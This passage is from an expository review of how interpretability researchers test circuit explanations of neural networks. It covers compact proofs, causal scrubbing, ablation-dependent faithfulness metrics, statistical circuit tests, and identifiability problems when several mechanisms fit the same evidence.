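The second method works because a single head averages what it attends to, so if the network is right on the simpler inputs built from an input's own numbers, it must also be right on that input. The third method saves more work, but its proof has to assume that the parts of the network the explanation leaves out take the worst possible value. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

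The program that carries out such a proof is a verifier. In the permutation study, it takes in the network's weights, a description of the task and a written-out explanation, which assigns each neuron to a representation and a pair of points. It returns a number that the network's true accuracy can't fall below. It does this in four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
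2. Work out by how much the right answer's logit beats every other logit in the idealized network.
3. Use the two sets of weights to calculate how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the lead is bigger than the possible difference.

Suppose the right answer leads by 6 in the idealized network, and the difference between the networks could reduce that lead by at most 4. Then the real network must get the answer right. If the difference could be 8, the real network may still be right, but the verifier can't count that pair as correct.

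The number the verifier returns has to be a valid lower limit even if the explanation is false. Otherwise an author could write "this network is always right" as the explanation, and the verifier would return 100%. With a sound verifier, a false explanation doesn't raise the number, because it produces an idealized network that differs a lot from the real one. Step 3 then gives a large possible difference, and few pairs count.

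Speed and a tight limit are informative only together. A program that always returns 0% is sound and instant but useless, while running every input gives the exact accuracy but takes longest. To get a high limit in less time, the verifier has to exploit something true about the weights. Since the idealized network treats all pairs alike, the verifier only has to run it once, and it spends most of its time comparing the two networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see this as a way to grade any causal explanation on accuracy and simplicity together. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, limits were tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely, though this accounted for at most 41% of the variation.

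### Half of the networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. Their verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, while running every input took 2.20 seconds. The verifier's time excludes the search for the explanation, which they repeated several times for each network. Keeping only the best result, as they did, is legitimate with a sound verifier, but the repeated searches mean the threefold speedup isn't a practical gain on a network this small. The speedup would grow for larger tasks of the same kind, because the verifier's running time rises with the square of the number of permutations, and brute force's rises with the cube.

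They could get no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. A verifier they built from the coset account returned 0% for every network.

That leaves 55 networks without a strong guarantee. Wu and colleagues found that 45 of these visibly do not fit the new explanation. In some, the direction $a$ varies between neurons. These networks also have a higher loss and larger weights, so training may have found a poorer solution. In others, neurons for some pairs of points are missing. The remaining ten or so seem to fit the explanation, but the proof was too loose to guarantee 95%.

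The claim that networks combine permutations using $\rho$-sets is well supported for roughly half of trained networks, but false if it means all of them. A researcher who had analyzed one network in detail could easily have picked one that fits and generalized from it. The explanation did worse on other tasks, where 48% of networks visibly violated it for permutations of four items and 78% did for even permutations of five. The older observations about single neurons held in all 100 of the main networks, but they don't explain how the network gets the answer.

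A result of 0% is much harder to interpret than a high one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a verifier involves judgment, and that their verifier may have been too pessimistic about cosets. The coset account explains part of what the neurons do, which the 0% doesn't reflect. They had to inspect the networks behind their own failures to find out whether the explanation or the proof was at fault. Even a high result covers only what was proved, in this case which answer gets the highest logit. They tried to prove similar bounds on the loss, which also depends on the network's confidence, and got nothing meaningful.

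### Proofs about larger models

Compact proofs can't yet settle disputes about large language models. Gross and colleagues identified the main obstacle in their one-layer networks. When they simplified several matrices separately, each simplification caused only a small error, and in practice the errors hardly built up. But they couldn't explain why, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst way, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

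Another obstacle was that researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. The paper shows how to derive a limit on a model's loss from any crosscoder, by following the error from layer to layer. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error after layer $l-1$, the next one is at most

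$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{new error in layer } l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer could double a difference, for example, twelve layers could multiply an early error by 4,096. The paper's main test model has only 33 million parameters and writes children's stories, and the method gives no useful limit for the model as a whole. It does give one for single MLP layers. Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron at once, and the paper reduces this by training the crosscoder to let one feature dominate each neuron.

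Other researchers prove narrower statements. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits with provable guarantees, and its experiments are on vision models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with language models and ask how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can stray from the original activations. They take a sentence, consider the activations that result from replacing its words with synonyms, and enclose these in a continuous region $\mathcal{H}$. They then look for the smallest $\delta$ for which they can prove that

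$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H},$$

meaning that no coordinate of the reconstruction is off by more than $\delta$. In the first layer of GPT-2, $\delta$ was typically below 1, about as much as the synonyms themselves could shift the activations. It was larger in later layers. The proof method isn't to blame for that, because direct searches for bad cases also found larger errors there. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with the proof in mind reduced the limit by about 90%.

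These guarantees apply to one layer at a time and only near the chosen sentences. To cover the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that everything one layer can output lies within the region they checked for the next. Their regions are still too small for that, by a factor of five at layer 6. Even a proof for the whole model would show only that the autoencoder's output stays close to the original activations, not that a feature labelled "repeated name" responds to repeated names.

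## Whether tests can tell a right circuit from a wrong one

Nobody can yet prove useful guarantees about a whole language model, so researchers usually judge a circuit by disabling the rest of the model and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. A high score is good evidence only if wrong circuits tend to score badly. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary-and-John task is the best case for checking this, because it is the most studied circuit in a language model.

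### How the 26 heads pick "Mary"

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, a version of activation patching that changes what a head sends along chosen routes and leaves its other connections alone. This let them separate a head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through other heads. They sorted the 26 heads into seven groups:

| Group | Where it acts | Proposed role |
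|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went", after the first "John" | Record that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Find "went" and pass on the same information |
| S-inhibition heads | "to" | Steer the name mover heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
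| Negative name mover heads | "to" | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | "to" | Copy the name if the name mover heads are off |

The evidence for these roles is uneven, and it is strongest for the three name mover heads. Wang and colleagues took the vector for a name, applied a head's fixed matrix to it, and checked whether the name was then among the five most likely tokens. For the name mover heads, it was among them more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

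Specific evidence also supports the steering step. When Wang and colleagues patched the four S-inhibition heads, the name mover heads paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The steering signal depended on the position of the first "John". Changing the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads to carry the wrong position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing them to carry a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

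Wang and colleagues ran fewer checks on the duplicate token and induction heads, for lack of time. They also left the MLP layers unexplained, although the model can't do the task when every MLP layer after the first is disabled. They found the eight backup heads only because disabling every name mover head reduced the logit difference by just 5%.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The backup heads showed that a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour and still leave out parts the model can use. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the circuit $C$ runs normally and mean ablation disables every other head. Let $M$ be the full model, and let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit with a set of heads $K$ also disabled.

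- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Completeness matters because a model might contain two identical circuits and need only one. A researcher who finds only the first will get a perfect faithfulness score. But if $K$ is that whole circuit, removing it leaves the researcher's account with no components to perform the task, while the model can still perform it with the second circuit.

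The Mary-and-John circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, giving a faithfulness error of 0.46. Its minimality scores were all at least 1% of the model's logit difference. This is a weak requirement because Wang and colleagues could choose a favourable $K$ for each head.

The circuit did worst on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. The circuit did well when they disabled random subsets or entire groups of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging subset by adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is not complete by the definition above.

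They also scored a simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness error was 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness than the circuit they published. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the search for damaging subsets found similarly large gaps between each circuit and the full model.

Scores on these criteria depend only on which heads are in the circuit, so they don't test the descriptions of what each head does. Swapping the descriptions of the name mover heads and the S-inhibition heads would not change any score.

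### Swapping whatever should be interchangeable

Causal scrubbing, a method Redwood Research published in 2022, tests descriptions of what a network computes. The researcher draws a simple diagram of the proposed computation and matches each step to a part of the network. If the description is right, and two inputs give a step the same value, then swapping the matching part's activations between those inputs should not much change the network's behavior.

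Suppose a network reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher claims that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the answers, and nothing depends on the third. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3. So while the network processes the first input, the researcher should be able to replace A's activation with the one from the second. The full procedure makes all such swaps at once, starting from the output:

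1. Pick an input at random.
2. For each part that feeds the current step and matters to it, pick another input at random that gives that part's step the same value.
3. For the parts that shouldn't matter, pick any input at random.
4. Go back through the parts that matter in the same way until reaching the network's input, then compute the output from the resulting mixture.

Redwood Research tested claims about a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance by swapping activations between inputs wherever a claim permitted it. Under a claim about which heads do which checks, plus one of two sets of details about how some heads work, the network kept 84% or 88% of its performance, depending on the set. With both sets, it kept 72%. A drop is expected if the details are slightly wrong, because a more detailed claim permits more swaps. The test of the most detailed claim combined activations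 from up to 51 inputs.

The usual account of induction heads, in which the head looks for a single matching token, did worse under this method, preserving only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by revising the account so that the head could match three tokens in a row and receive information through more routes.

Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the Mary-and-John paper, later ran causal scrubbing on that circuit. The circuit kept 50% of the logit difference when the MLP layers could pass on information freely, and 22% under a stricter version of the hypothesis. Both figures varied greatly between sentences. Variengien said they were lower than the original 87% because resampling does more damage than mean ablation, and because causal scrubbing restricts the routes between heads as well as the choice of heads. Variengien thought less of the explanation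 afterwards, but didn't think the results seriously undermined the paper's claims.

A score of 50% is hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret these numbers. For example, the bracket network's 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 anyone could get by giving the same probability every time without looking at the brackets. The score is still 72% because zero on the scale is the loss with shuffled labels, and the network is so confident that this loss is very high. Shlegeris came to see the project mainly as a source of negative results, which helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research.

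A false hypothesis can also pass. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small programs whose workings were known. For a program that adds four digits, the method scored 24 hypotheses about the order of addition, and those that got more of the order wrong scored worse. But it failed on a program that adds a list of numbers and always overshoots by 2. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis was that the program ignores it. Swapping that number sometimes cancels the program's error and sometimes doubles it, so the average error stays at 2 and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Checking the inputs one by one would have exposed the mistake.

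### The same circuit under other ablations

A faithfulness score also depends on choices that authors often treat as technical details. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. They then retested the Mary-and-John circuit, changing one choice at a time:

| Change to the original test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
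|---|---|
| Disable connections between heads instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Substitute activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions at which each head should act | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the average | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues made claims about connections at particular positions, so the fairest test keeps those connections at those positions and disables all the others. The circuit's median score on this test was well above 100%, meaning that it favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because large errors in opposite directions cancel.

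Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that still performs the task must include the components that compute it. Mean ablation keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Either could be reasonable to study, but "the circuit for this task" could refer to different sets of heads unless the author states the ablation.

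### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the judgment that a score is high enough with three pass-or-fail tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit should do better than the full model about half the time (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** once the circuit is off, the rest of the model's score on an input should be unrelated to the full model's score on it.
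- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should usually matter more than removing a useless one. To get useless connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows the mechanism in advance. The other four came from trained networks. Among these, the Docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation, and the Greater-Than circuit completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

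| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass in the main results, fail in the appendix |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both GPT-2 circuits failed every test. The Mary-and-John circuit did better than the model on only 24% of inputs. Shi and colleagues could remove about a fifth of its connections, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits nine-tenths the size of the whole model, but a random circuit of that size probably lacks something crucial.

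A circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every input fails the equivalence test, while one that is far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest passes. A circuit also passes the equivalence or independence test when the test finds no significant problem in the data, so passing is easier with a small dataset. The induction dataset contained only 40 passages. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass, so we can't yet call the tests severe.

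### When the worse circuit gets the better score

A score with no clear meaning could still help in choosing between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts as how close each circuit's output probabilities were to the model's. On another 100, they measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer (or, for Greater-Than, a valid year). They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on this second measure.

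They first edited known circuits, replacing anywhere from one component to three quarters of them with others. On Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits when the replacement activations came from other prompts (resampling). With zero ablation it misranked 53.4%, about the same as chance, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were on average 25.5 percentage points worse. But zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. When they compared the published Mary-and-John circuit with edited versions of it, faithfulness misranked 33.9% of pairs under mean ablation and only 3.9% under zero ablation.

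Next they compared circuits from four automatic discovery methods. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of each connection from gradients, ACDC removes connections by patching them, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. These are the rates on four tasks in trained language models:

| Method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero | Average loss from misranking, resampling |
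|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Two other ways of scoring faithfulness, by logit difference and by probability difference, misranked similar shares of pairs under resampling.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Disabling the rest of the network changes the inputs to the circuit's own components, so a circuit can score well because it works with the replaced signals rather than because it is closer to the original computation. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error appeared on both sets of prompts and amounted to at least half a point. They then restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations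 per pair. In 96 pairs, this gave the better circuit the better score on both sets. In 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections could be enough.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the errors, but it would be stronger with a control showing how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking, which the main text doesn't report. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the restored signals may supply information that a circuit couldn't compute on its own.

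A more basic limitation is that their measure of behaviour also relies on resampling. The jump to 53.4% therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rank the circuits differently, but it isn't independent evidence that resampling ranks them correctly. If Miller and colleagues are correct, the two methods may be testing different tasks.

This objection doesn't apply to the rates in the resampling column, because both measures used the same kind of ablation. But the average loss there was only one or two points on a test of 100 prompts, so many of the reversals could be chance differences between near-equal circuits. Some were clearly more serious, with a loss of at least five points in 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs of edited circuits in the language models under resampling.

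The choice of measure also changes how good the published circuits look. The Mary-and-John circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99% of test prompts, although it had lost at least half of the logit difference under causal scrubbing. Agreement depends only on which answer ranks highest, so a circuit can have a much smaller logit difference than the model and still agree with it. The published Docstring circuit agreed with the model on only 34% of prompts, and three of the four discovery methods did better on average.

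### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers don't have to rely on behaviour if they already know the right circuit. Besides Tracr, Geng and colleagues describe InterpBench, a set of small, semi-synthetic transformers with specified circuits. They also mention MIB, a 2025 benchmark that standardizes tests of how well methods locate circuits and the variables they compute.

Even when the program a network implements is known, the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues studied a Tracr network that computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Three discovery algorithms seemed to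 make mistakes on this network because the answer key was based on zero ablation, while the algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it. When the key matched the ablation method and all three algorithms were set to work on connections, they recovered the circuit perfectly.

Geng and colleagues' results on InterpBench show a problem with judging circuits by behaviour. On nine of the ten networks, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the network more often on average than the planted circuit did, and on the tenth they tied. In one case the figures were 100% for EAP-IG and 97.8% for the planted circuit. Someone who chose the circuit with the best agreement would have rejected the true mechanism.

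The usual objection to these benchmarks is that planted mechanisms may be tidier than learned ones. A compiled program need not contain backup heads, for example. Some evidence supports this objection. The Tracr circuits passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests, but no circuit from a trained network did. Among automatically discovered circuits, resampling misranked 18.0% of pairs in the language models and 8.7% in InterpBench, though the tasks and circuits also differed. A method that fails on a planted circuit is probably unreliable, but one that succeeds there may still fail on a trained model.

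Researchers can instead compare a proposed circuit with a published one, but this test is only as reliable as the original research. It is also a poor test for AI agents that do interpretability work, because an agent that gives the published answer may have remembered it from its training text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 described the name mover and S-inhibition heads and listed the numbers of individual heads, but wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

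### Readable circuits that the model does not use

Another approach is to train models that are easier to analyze. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all the weights are zero. They pruned these models, removing as much as they could while keeping performance on a narrow task, and found small circuits that people could understand. A 2026 replication mostly reproduced these results, but found that the pruned circuits could do something different from the full model.

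The replication included a null control, which was a nonsense version of the task. In the real task, the model completes sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There was no reason to expect the model to contain a circuit for this, yet pruning produced one that was more than 95% accurate. It needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. The larger size was some warning, but the circuit was still small enough that a researcher could have mistaken it for a discovery.

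Some parts also did different jobs before and after pruning. One node responded to women's names in the pruned circuit but to men's names in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head attended to the name in the full model but equally to every word after pruning, and the pruned model got the answer by other means. An explanation based on either pruned circuit would be easy to understand but would describe the full model incorrectly.

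Smaller circuits weren't necessarily better. The replication adopted zero ablation early on because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same level of performance, but mean ablation may have been more faithful. The same caution applies to *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which recommends its own replacement method partly because it finds smaller circuits with lower loss.

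The clearest failure involved sentences with two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Every sentence used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. But across 77 successful pruning runs that differed only in their random choices, many circuits got nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong. The sentences used for pruning couldn't have revealed this, because both rules give the same answer on all of them.

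## Whether the evidence singles out one mechanism

Statisticians would say that the sentences used to prune the "him" and "her" circuits did not identify the rule that the full model follows.

A quantity is identifiable if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. Suppose a device multiplies its input by $a+b$. We can work out the sum from the device's inputs and outputs, but no amount of this data is enough to determine $a$ alone, since $a=1$ and $b=4$ give the same outputs as $a=2$ and $b=3$. All pairs with the same sum form an equivalence class. In the terms that Joshi and colleagues borrow from causal inference, the pair is identifiable only "up to" this class, meaning that the data determine which class the pair belongs to but not which pair in the class it is.

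A circuit passes a sufficiency test if it reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network is off. Passing doesn't show that the full network produces the behaviour only through that circuit, which is what calling it "the circuit" implies.

### Two paths to one answer

A toy network reads a number $x$, either 0 or 1, and should output "yes" when $x$ is 1. Paths P and Q each copy $x$ to the last neuron, which adds its inputs and outputs "yes" if the total is above 0.5.

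| Paths left on | Total when $x=1$ | Total when $x=0$ | Right on both inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| P only | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Q only | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No |

The candidate circuits P and Q each pass a sufficiency test but fail a necessity test, because disabling either one alone changes no answers. Together they pass both tests, but the pair isn't minimal. One researcher could publish P as the circuit and another Q, with identical scores.

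Testing all four combinations shows that either path is enough. The answers alone can't show whether Q is always active or takes over only when P is off, as a backup head might. The total can, because it is 2 when both paths are on, which means Q is active even when P is on. The size of the equivalence class therefore depends on what the researcher measures. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

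### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested each candidate circuit by deleting everything outside it, and 85 circuits still got every test example right. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

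They also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They matched the steps of these two algorithms to groups of neurons and checked whether swapping activations between inputs always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

These counts overstate how many distinct mechanisms there are. The circuits didn't have to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only in idle connections, and the same algorithm in different neurons counts as a separate explanation. But the two XOR algorithms have different intermediate steps, and both passed an interventional test perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

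Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Nobody can list every circuit interpretation for a language model, so these results can't show how many would fit one equally well.

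### Circuits that only looked specialized

Makou and colleagues sampled the class in language models instead of listing it. They used five Pythia models, which have public training text and range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, and should predict D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition. They ran the discovery method ACDC three times per condition on each model, which gave 75 circuits.

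The circuits seemed to show that models copy rare and common words differently. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger. Circuits from the same frequency band also shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92% of the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands were right on only 72% of the rarer ones.

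Further tests supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers added the connections that appeared in only one condition to those common to all five and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the connections came from. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. That result depends on the definition of the shared core, since connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71%.

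Even repeated runs on one band gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs, yet circuits from different runs were about equally accurate on one another's test data. ACDC removes connections one at a time, so when two connections can substitute for each other, a tiny difference in the inputs can determine which one stays.

Removing any one of these circuits, with everything else left on, cut accuracy to below 0.5%. So, unlike the toy network, the models had no complete second circuit that could take over. The alternatives seem to share essential parts and differ in interchangeable ones.

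Coarse scoring had helped hide this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the discovery method rejected. Scored this way, the strict core looked 22 to 85 percentage points more accurate than it did with only its own connections. The gap was 85 points in the largest model, where a core that could barely do the task looked nearly complete.

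A test that never finds specialization would have given the same negative result, so Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew it existed. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used attention heads for copying and MLP layers for the table. The full procedure detected the difference in all six. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and circuits for different rules shared far fewer connections than repeated circuits for the same rule.

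This control makes the main result much more convincing, but the two rules differ far more than two versions of copying would. A little specialization remains possible. Band-specific connections helped their own band by an extra 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, but this advantage disappeared under zero ablation. Makou and colleagues take this as a sign that resampling produced the advantage. However, zero ablation left the larger models almost unable to do the task, so there was little advantage left to detect. The models also settled on their answer in later layers for rare words than for common ones, a difference that the circuit comparison didn't reveal.

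### When any network matches any algorithm

The swapping test on the XOR network is an example of causal abstraction, a framework for deciding whether a network implements a given algorithm. If it does, changing a step in the algorithm should have the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

One algorithm for the Mary-and-John task has a single intermediate variable, $v$, which records which name is repeated, the first or the second. In "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second name is repeated, so the algorithm outputs "Mary". If we replace $v$ with its value from a sentence that repeats the first name, the algorithm should output "John".

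To make the same change in the network, a researcher needs an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as new coordinates. Some of these, $z_v$, stand for $v$, and the rest, $z_{\text{rest}}$, stand for everything else. The researcher takes $z_v$ from the second sentence, keeps $z_{\text{rest}}$ from the first, and converts back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(z_v^{\text{second}},\, z_{\text{rest}}^{\text{first}}\big).$$

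The network then continues from $h'$. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's output. Researchers train $\phi$ to maximize this share.

Whether the evidence singles out one mechanism depends on which maps researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task. Their main conditions are that different inputs always give different activations, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps. Under the first condition, a vector identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can compute from the vector what any algorithm would compute. The map can then produce an $h'$ that makes the network give the required answer,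 which leads the researcher to credit the network with the map's computation.

The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments went further. Pythia models with random weights can't do the Mary-and-John task, yet with a flexible map they matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps, so the method completely failed this null control. The experiments also showed an easy way to catch the problem, which is to test a map on names that weren't in its training data. Accuracy on those names was low.

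### The price of assuming linearity

Researchers usually make the test informative again by allowing only linear maps, typically rotations. This assumes that networks store each variable along fixed directions in their activations. Under this restriction, the match with the Mary-and-John algorithm was poor at the start of training and, as one would hope, improved roughly as the model learned the task.

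But if a network stores a variable nonlinearly, the linear test will reject a correct claim about it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of this for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but cites small recurrent networks with clearly nonlinear representations. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for nonlinear encoding strong. They found no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be, and a linear test can't settle whether networks encode variables linearly.

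Linear maps can also be too permissive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which a language model is given an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The model also has a direction that determines whether it outputs "is" or "are". A linear map can define a coordinate halfway between the neuron's direction and this one. Copying this coordinate's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then also shifts the vector along the second direction, and the model outputs "are". The test would suggest that the model chooses verbs by the subject's gender.

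They found this effect in a real Pythia model. They also found a more plausible false lead in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The model might have a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map made the swaps work. Yet when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. Other components may have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the model doesn't use those dimensions. But the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For verb number, a variable that the model does use, the two directions could be aligned.

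### Claiming less or assuming more

When researchers can't further narrow down the explanations that fit their evidence, they can honestly claim only what is true of all of them, unless they add assumptions that rule some out and state those assumptions.

Claiming only what the competing explanations share is safer, but they may share very little. All the explanations of the XOR network share the claim that it computes XOR, which we knew before analyzing it. Researchers also have to know which explanations fit the evidence, and three runs of one discovery method give only a small sample of them.

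Adding assumptions allows more detailed conclusions, but these are only as reliable as the assumptions. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of autoencoder that provably recovers the concepts that vary between paired texts, up to their order and scale. The method can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. The assumption that they don't is useful because others can check it against the data. Linearity is harder to check, so claims that depend on it need extra support, such as tests on new names and on random networks.

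Uniqueness can matter even when an explanation lets people predict or control the model, because a rival explanation may agree with it only on the inputs tested so far. The two pronoun rules, for example, were equally good until a sentence had two people of the same gender. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation is useful in these ways, and point out that physics has two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things and make the same predictions. But those formulations agree everywhere, while rival explanations of a network may not.

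I̶n̶ ̶p̶r̶a̶c̶t̶i̶c̶e̶,̶ claiming less often means choosing a coarser grain.

In modular addition, for example, the claims about the steps that the Clock and the Pizza share held up, even though the claim about the step where they differ did not. Makou and colleagues' circuits also agree at a coarser level. Their lists of connections varied from run to run, but in the models above 70 million parameters, many of the connections common to all conditions involved induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token. The claim that these models copy using both kinds of head has much better support than any list of connections.

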